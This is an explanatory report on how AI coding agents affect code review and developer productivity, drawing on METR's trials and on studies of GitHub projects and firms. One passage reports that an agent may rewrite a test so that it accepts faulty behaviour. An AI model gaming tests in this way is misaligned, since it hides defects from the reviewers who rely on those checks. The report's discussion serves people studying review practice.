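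Agarwal and colleagues say that whether a review policy adds or removes delay depends on how the team sets it. For example, suppose a team produces 20 changes a day and can review 15 of them carefully. If every change needs a person's approval, the queue grows by five a day and reaches 50 after two working weeks. If only the four changes that affect payments or logins need a person's approval, there is no queue. Some of the disagreement may also come from different starting points. Requiring a person to check payment code adds delay if the team used to check nothing, but removes delay if it used to check everything.

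Osmani would set the amount of review by asking what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use and how many people need to understand it. A configuration change would get a linter and a quick look. A change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and approval from a person responsible for that system. CodeRabbit sorts its own changes similarly, and Gill says most of the low-risk ones go out without human review. The company also counts the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their changes until their record improves.

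It is hard to know how risky a change is before reading it. One line of configuration can turn off a login check, so a rule based on size or file type might let it through with only a quick look. Tests are another example. In the GitHub records, projects that merged some changes unread skipped human review for 69% of agents' test changes and 25% of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects were sorting by perceived risk. But Osmani tells reviewers to read test changes more carefully than the code, because an agent may rewrite a test to accept faulty behaviour.

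### What happened on GitHub

The records cover 2,860 projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, and run to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, still much less than the roughly eight hours for a person's.

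The typical project merged almost nothing unread in any month, so the high figure in 2025 came from a minority of projects. The later fall may mean that those projects became more careful, or that more cautious projects started using agents later and brought the average down.

Other records show gaps in how AI-assisted work is checked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source projects from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this share hardly changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. They reviewed a smaller share of those with more evidence of automation. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that peripheral developers were more likely than core developers to merge agents' work without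 running continuous integration checks.

### Does the agent's operator count as a reviewer?

A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it has given the change an independent review only if the agent counts as its author. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review. The figures are averages across projects for the whole period, including the early months when much agent work went unread.

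| People who reviewed the change | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the agent's operator | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The last two rows give an independent review rate of 48% for human pull requests. For agent pull requests, the same rows give 25% if the agent counts as a tool. If the agent counts as the author, its operator's review is also independent, and the rate rises to nearly 66%. Whether agent code gets independent review more or less often than human code therefore depends on how we define the agent's role.

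Whether an operator's own reading should count as review depends on the purpose of review. An operator who reads the code carefully can catch mistakes, but may be less strict because they want the feature finished. If the purpose is to spread knowledge, it makes more sense to require a second reader, because otherwise nobody else on the team has seen the change. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 25,264 agent pull requests in which one developer usually did both the reviewing and the fixing. GitHub also applies the stricter standard to its own cloud agent by not letting the person who requested the work approve it.

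### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

Review counts are a poor measure of how carefully people read. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from about 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell.

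Agarwal and colleagues say this is the opposite of what they found, but both could be true. People may have started looking at more of the agents' pull requests while paying less attention to each. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown used to approving agents' work. They argue that people whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the agents also received updates during 2025, and better code would give even an attentive reviewer less to comment on. The study had no measure of code quality that could separate these explanations.

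*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ESEM in October 2026, casts doubt on whether agents are changing code review at all. It compared 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents, with 228 developers from projects without agent activity as a control group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after adoption, but the same thing happened in the control projects, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development.

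Without its control group, the study would have seemed to confirm that agents make reviewers careless. The study doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause, though, because developers in the control projects could have used a chatbot without leaving a trace on GitHub. Its result also conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that approval rose only for agents' work.

Testing improved slightly after projects adopted agents, and pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Awan counts the longer descriptions as extra documentation by developers, but agents often write them, so some of the added length may have required no effort from developers.

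### Inside companies

One company's records show that human review declined. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software business whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

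The predicted drop in quality did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not clearly followed by more bug fixes. He et al. rule out only a sudden decline, because these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. The data also came from a single company, which did not limit spending on AI tools and had a public target that rewarded merging.

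For a November 2026 survey, LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders at many companies in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. According to Kerner, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Both findings suit the commercial interests of the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells separate AI review.

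In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of these organisations have given up human review. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. At He and colleagues' company, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, which an engineer could truthfully report as manual review.

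The answers also show that many teams are far from sorting changes by risk. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. Just 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach customers, so most would struggle to tell whether a lighter review policy was working.

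LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Osmani's rule that whoever clicks "merge" owns the result doesn't identify an owner in this scenario, because the merge is automatic.

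## METR's attempts to measure how much AI speeds up developers

A team can merge more pull requests without getting more done, because an engineer can split the same work into smaller pieces. Counting lines of code has a similar flaw, since an agent may write a longer program that does the same thing. METR, a research non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has tried to avoid both problems by timing developers on tasks they described in advance. It is interested in developer speed partly because AI that speeds up programmers could also speed up the development of AI.

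### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment, a randomised controlled trial that ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial worked on open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

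Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They typically recorded their screens, submitted their changes for review as usual, and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on corrections reviewers requested. They had described each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't pick easier work once they knew they had AI.

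Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could be very small or severe. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the researchers used the developers' own forecasts to correct for this.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well.

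### Why AI might slow an expert down

The developers could have ignored the AI whenever it wasted their time, so a slowdown needs an explanation. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, unclear evidence for ten and evidence against six.

One of the five is the optimism itself, because a developer who believes a tool is saving time will keep using it. The recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers (about 4% of their time), and review and clean up the AI's output (about 9%).

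Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.

The other three causes concern the setting. The projects were large and complicated, which made mistakes more likely. Developers also relied on knowledge nobody had written down, such as the fact that an odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. Finally, they already knew how to do most of the work, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they rated as familiar. In contrast, a developer who had never used git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically) estimated that AI had saved three hours on a task involving them.

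Sixteen people are too few to test so many explanations separately, and the researchers acknowledge this. But the explanations are consistent with one another, and they suggest that a newcomer to a small project might have had a very different result.

They may also help explain why the same models did well on benchmarks. In early tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects by themselves, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checked only the core function would miss those faults. Joel Becker, who co-led the trial, gave a talk on this gap between benchmarks and ordinary work at a conference run by AI Engineer.

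### Objections to the trial

Perhaps the most obvious objection the paper answers is that the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. METR gave them basic training, and those with previous Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others. Participants didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use either. Becker and colleagues concede that people with much more experience might have gained speed.

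Another objection is that developers took longer with AI because they did more. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though a difference that large could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than those who said it hadn't. Whether or not AI was allowed, the finished changes seemed similar in quality and corrections after review took about as long.

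Most developers used similar editors with and without AI, and that group still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to explain the result. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. The models were among the best available at the time, so the complaint that METR tested weak ones is unfounded, but the study doesn't show how later models affect speed.

The researchers could not rule out every problem with the study. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so they might have saved the ones with AI for when they were tired. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been content to work more slowly for that reason. Timing the tasks would capture the lost speed but not the saved effort.

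METR says its trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that future systems will fail to speed up the 16 who took part. It also says the trial doesn't show that none of the 16 gained from AI, and some probably did.

Another worry, which later proved important, was that developers who relied heavily on AI might have stayed away because joining meant doing half their tasks without it. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason.

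### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming popular. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they considered its data unreliable. The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including newer and smaller ones.

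METR reports changes in time, which people often misread as changes in speed. A developer who takes 18% less time on a task is working about 22% faster, because speed is the inverse of time and 1 divided by 0.82 is about 1.22. The difference between the two percentages grows with the time saved. Halving the time doubles the speed, and the tenfold speed-up that Lopopolo estimated at OpenAI would require a 90% cut in time.

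| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI had no effect. The change among returning developers is suggestive because METR had measured them months earlier. But only ten of the original 16 returned, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

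### Who and what went missing

METR (2026) thinks the real benefit was probably larger than these figures suggest. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study lost some of the people who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

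Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is (7 × 5% + 3 × 60%) ÷ 10, or 21.5%. If the developer leaves the three tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%.

Randomisation can't correct this bias, because developers decide which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomly assigned. It allows a fair comparison among the submitted tasks but can't account for the ones left out. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

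Some developers also dropped tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the dropped tasks were the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

Agents made it harder to time tasks, because a developer can work on one task while an agent works on another. If the agent takes 40 minutes and the developer gives it ten minutes of attention, either figure could be recorded as the time for the task. Recording 40 minutes leaves out the other work the developer did meanwhile, while recording ten leaves out the time lost switching back and forth. METR considered this less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it could bias the result in either direction.

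METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit. That seems reasonable for the missing tasks, because several developers said which kind they were withholding. It is less certain for the result as a whole, because some of the other problems may not bias the estimate in the same direction. For example, developers said the quality of their work differed between conditions, and a task can take less time because someone wrote fewer tests.

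Based on the data and what participants had said, METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### How people quote the two experiments

METR's studies have produced enough different numbers that people can cite whichever suits them. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, April 2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten people, its interval included zero, and METR had warned against relying on it. The posts also converted the figure incorrectly, because an 18% cut in time would be a 22% gain in speed.

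Some of the confusion came from METR's post, which describes the result as "a speedup of -18%". That sounds like a slowdown to anyone who doesn't know that the minus sign means less time.

Bowley overcorrects when he writes that METR "couldn't complete" the experiment and that developers will no longer work without AI. METR collected and published data from 57 people, all of whom had agreed to do some of their work without it. METR judged that refusals to work without AI affected a minority of developers and tasks, though perhaps the most interesting ones.

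Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the first trial as showing that developers who used AI were 20% slower than those who didn't. But the trial compared randomised tasks, not two groups of people. A difference between users and non-users could arise because weaker programmers were keener to use AI, and randomising the tasks makes that explanation much less plausible. METR itself rounded the figure to 20% in its February post. The usual summary, "19% slower", is also imprecise, because taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times the speed, which is 16% slower.

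Moon (2026) told managers who had cited sceptical research to delay buying AI tools that "the methodological floor has been pulled out" from under their argument. But METR withdrew its confidence only in the second experiment and did not retract the first. Managers who used the 2025 result to predict what agents would do in 2026 already had weak grounds for doing so, because METR had warned against that use in the paper. Moon's better point is that experiments that time people on a fixed set of tasks miss work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

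### Faster work and more valuable work

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) addresses that problem by separating three measures of AI's benefit: on the tasks people would have done anyway, on the tasks they do now that they have AI, and in the value of the work. These can differ a great deal.

For example, suppose AI lets a researcher finish a normal 40-hour week of work in 30 hours. She spends the other ten hours building dashboards to display her data, which would have taken 80 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say she worked three times as fast. On her usual tasks alone, she was 1.33 times as fast. If the dashboards are only as useful to her team as 16 hours of her normal work, the value of her week rose from 40 to 56 hours of normal work, a factor of 1.4.

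Before AI, she would never have spent 80 hours on dashboards, because they weren't worth that much time. AI made them quick enough to be worth building. Counting all the time they would have taken by hand as time saved exaggerates what she and her team gained. The same is true of Willison's half-hour projects with a hundred commits and thorough tests, if he would not otherwise have built them.

Three days later, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, that asked about speed and value. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 48 founders and managers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On the three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

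In one question about value, METR asked respondents how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of them, without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. METR had expected certain pairs of questions to produce similar answers or answers that differed in a particular direction, and was surprised when they didn't. People may not have a stable figure in mind for something so hypothetical.

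The sample was also far from random. METR recruited people from GitHub, academic directories, X and its employees' networks. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. Heavy users reported larger gains. The respondents were probably keener on AI than most programmers, so the medians would be a poor guide to an ordinary company.

METR examined seven people who had claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others' claims. A fifth person's agents seemed to be producing an impressive amount, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It didn't have enough information to judge the last two.

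### Why self-reports run high

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The respondents' memories are another reason for caution. The median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was under way. Participants in that trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but METR found that they were wrong. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that the survey respondents were wrong too, but the similarity between the two estimates isn't evidence that either was right.

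DX, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, asks developers how many hours AI saves them. In late 2025 it reported an average of about 3.6 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week would therefore get 43.6 hours of work done in that time, working about 1.09 times as fast. This is far below the threefold median in METR's survey, probably in part because DX's figure covers the whole working week, including meetings and other activities that AI doesn't affect. METR also surveyed a group that was keener on AI, and did so later.

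DX's figure sounds more modest, but it has the same weakness as METR's survey, because developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. A developer in the 2025 trial who spent ten hours on tasks with AI would typically have believed the work would take 12.5 hours without it, and told a survey that AI saved them 2.5 hours. Going by the trial's average, the work would have taken about 8.4 hours without AI, so the developer actually lost about 1.6 hours.

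AI companies have used similar surveys to judge how fast their own research is accelerating. METR (2026), reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, said that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. On the forum LessWrong, wunan cited the 2025 trial to dismiss a reported median twofold gain among Anthropic's power users. The trial is a good reason to doubt the size of such claims, but it can't be used to correct them, because it measured how far 16 open-source developers misjudged the effect of early 2025 tools on their speed. The error could be larger or smaller for a researcher using a much better model.

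METR has looked for evidence that depends less on people's guesses. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to explore whether such records could put an upper limit on productivity gains. A transcript shows what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have taken to do it, and whether they would have done it at all.

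### Two models, one task

By November 2026, METR had found a way around the refusals by giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, who randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had up to eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

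Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Participants in the pilot didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back a favourite task. Counting only active human time also avoids having to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent is running alone. But the pilot has no group without AI, so the 1.8 measures only how much better one model was than another. It can't be compared with the 0.84 or the 1.22 from the earlier experiments, and it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 made people faster or slower than working by hand.

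The task also suited agents well because a script's running time is a single number that they can measure after every attempt, much as Sumner's agents could run Bun's tests. The result comes from one task in a pilot, which METR published as a note that had received less review than its main research.

Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports a contrasting result from a November paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. Claude Code users who had relied on it went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, but merged work at nearly the same rate. Five other model upgrades in 2026 brought no reliable increase either. Starting to use a coding agent made a much bigger difference than changing its model.

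The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so developers may have lost less by going back to it. Some of the code they merged in June was probably already waiting for review when they lost access to Fable 5. Fable 5 may also have saved them time that they spent on something other than more pull requests. Hua's study was observational and narrow, so it can't show which explanation is right.

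### What METR measured at Anthropic

The much-quoted claim of "twice as fast" comes from a different kind of study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data.

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how fast its engineers worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies'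 models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that each engineer now does twice as much, because models can also improve when a company has more staff, more computing power or better ideas. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the result as a warning that AI may soon improve itself with little human help. That forecast is about AI progress, and it does not imply that a team maintaining a payroll system has doubled its output.

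Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic gets done. He based the calculation on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He points out that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. The calculation assumes that each line of the new code is as good as the older code and no more verbose. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

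## A study of 718 firms: more code, no clear rise in finished work

Kwa's estimate starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged, but more code doesn't always mean more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) compare the two across hundreds of companies. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but did not review its science.

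The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data include about 300 million work events, such as commits, finished tasks and calendar meetings. It found that firms wrote much more code after adopting coding agents but did not finish significantly more work. A November revision with newer data made the finding about finished work less certain.

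### How the comparison works

Unlike METR, which randomly chose the tasks that allowed AI, Chen and Stratton could not choose which firms bought agents. Comparing each firm before and after adoption would not have been enough, because its output might have grown anyway. They therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that have adopted a tool with firms that have not yet adopted it, over the same months.

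Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between February and August, the early adopter goes from 100 finished tasks a month to 125, while the other goes from 100 to 110. Without agents, the early adopter would presumably also have finished 10 more tasks a month, so the estimated effect is 15 tasks a month. The study combines such comparisons across many firms and adoption dates.

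The main assumption is that, without agents, early adopters would have followed the same path as late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because firms go through security checks, legal approval and small trials before buying such tools, and the length of that process varies for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. But firms also choose when to start the process. If the early adopter bought agents because it was about to launch a large product, and would have reached 120 tasks without them, the true effect is only five tasks.

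The study counts a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the new tool, so the results understate the effect on those who do. The records of AI use cover only Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A firm that used only Codex might therefore be counted as a non-adopter, which would also make the measured effect too small.

### What changed after adoption

In the August version, agents raised the number of lines of code added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants had raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. The 23% rise in pull requests roughly matches a LeadDev survey of engineers. Kerner reports that half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools.

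Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks. In Jira, a task is an "issue" and a whole project or feature is an "epic". The study counts an issue as resolved once the code is running in the live product. Resolved issues and epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant. The data ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but not a gain of 5% or 10%.

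Chen and Stratton detected no change in employment. They ruled out agents reducing a firm's total workforce, as recorded on LinkedIn, by more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A 10% fall would be within that range, so the study is weak evidence that engineering jobs are safe.

The paper attributes the gap between code and finished work to code review. According to its abstract, reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, gives the sizes of these effects. Average review time rose by 49%. Reviewers requested changes on about 13 of every 100 pull requests before adoption and about 25 after. The average pull request did not get significantly larger.

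### The November revision

The revised paper uses data up to August 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports its main results. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms.

| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
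|---|---|---|
| Firms in the study | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper limit of 12%. The earlier calculation wasn't necessarily wrong, because that limit applied only to the firms and months in the data. The first data set ended before Claude Fable 5 and several other stronger models came out. Better agents may explain the increase, but the sample of firms also changed, so the comparison can't establish that. Even the newer data end before Fable 5.2 came out in November.

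In the revised version, finished work still rose much less than code. But it is no longer accurate to cite the study as proof that agents have no effect on what firms deliver.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to deliver a feature. Coding takes 30 hours, review takes 20, and the other 50 are spent deciding what to build, designing it, testing it and releasing it. If agents make coding 1.3 times as fast, coding takes 23.1 hours, which saves 6.9. If review then takes 49% longer, review takes 29.8 hours, which adds 9.8. The feature now takes 102.9 hours, 2.9 more than before.

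Even if review took no longer than before, saving 6.9 hours would let the team deliver only about 7% more features in the same time. If coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so the team would be at most 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* uses the same reasoning to estimate that doubling the speed of coding would improve the whole process by 15% to 25%.

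The other 50 hours may also contain bottlenecks. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* argues that product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures delayed software long before agents arrived. It cites data from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, showing that activity on separate lines of development grew enormously while the rate of changes to the main code stayed flat or fell.

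The example uses invented shares and treats 30% more lines of code as coding 1.3 times as fast, though some of the extra lines may be padding. It also ignores the increase in pull requests. If a team had 23% more of them and each took 49% longer to review, review would take 36.7 hours.

The example's biggest simplification is treating review time as hours of work. According to Woodruff, the revised study measures the time between submitting a pull request and getting it approved. A change that waits two days for approval instead of one doesn't take anyone an extra day of work, and its author can start something else in the meantime. Using the revised figures of 44% and 56.1% in the example would again give a small predicted loss, yet firms resolved more issues.

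The revised paper also estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. For the invented team, that would mean 6.8 fewer hours of coding and 8.7 more hours of review, so its total hours would barely change. At the average firm in the study, these changes came with 13.7% more resolved issues. This is a modest gain, whereas the calculation based on waiting time showed a loss.

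*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Three generations of AI tools together increased commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. Pipeline Mag quotes figures of 240%, 80% and 30% from a version of the paper with more than 500,000 developers.

A June 2026 post about that paper, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, explains the paper's economic model in terms of Amdahl's law. The model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other. A value of 0.25 is close to that, so writing more code would achieve little unless teams could also review more of it.

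### Why did reviews take longer?

One explanation is that reviewers have too much to read. If so, the remedies would be more reviewers, more AI review or fewer submissions. Firms had already tried the first two. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14% after adoption, and nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools by March 2026. But those tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests, so the study can't show what heavy use of AI review would do.

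Reviewers requested changes almost twice as often, which higher volume alone doesn't explain, because overloaded reviewers might instead have approved more pull requests after a glance. In the revised data, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and the review itself took 58.5% longer, so the longer queue accounts for only part of the delay.

Pipeline Mag concludes that agents are submitting worse drafts. If that is the cause, adding reviewers would not fix it, and in Chen and Stratton's model the remedy is better technology. A team could also make the agent pass more checks, or have the engineer read the code before asking a colleague to read it.

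This argument depends on pull requests staying the same size, because a longer change gives reviewers more to object to even if each line is as good as before. Other sources give differing figures on size. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* found that AI-assisted pull requests were 18% larger. If a third of a firm's pull requests were AI-assisted, the firm's average size would rise by only 6%, which the study could easily miss. Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, reported a 154% increase in pull request size in teams that used AI heavily.

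Stricter rules could have the same effect on the numbers as worse drafts. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the engineer's company started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. The project's only approver looked at the junior's work about once a week. The company could appoint more approvers or apply the rule only to risky changes. Better agents would not shorten the wait unless the company also relaxed the rule. Woodruff points out that this is one anecdote from 21 interviews, so nobody knows how common such rules are.

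Averages for whole firms can't separate the effect of worse drafts from the effect of stricter rules. To do that, researchers would need to know when each firm changed its rules, or ask reviewers to judge old and new code changes without telling them which came from agents.

Finally, firms may have produced more than Jira recorded. In a post about a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may have spent the time they saved on more tests, more thorough reviews and repairs to old code. The dashboards in METR's example might never have had a Jira issue. If Jira missed such work, firms would need a better measure of output before they changed how they review code.

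Chen and Stratton tested part of this explanation by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time didn't change, so firms do not seem to have been resolving fewer but larger issues. The test can't detect unrecorded work, or a better solution to a task of the same size. Even if a lot of output is missing from Jira, that doesn't explain why reviews took longer.

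### Is slow review a failure?

Two days before he wrote about the revised paper, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without reading it, and that more of what they ship breaks. He withdrew both claims after seeing that reviews had become longer and that bug reports per developer had not risen significantly. He now thinks reviewers are catching poor code and sending it back, so he sees the bottleneck as a sign that review is working.

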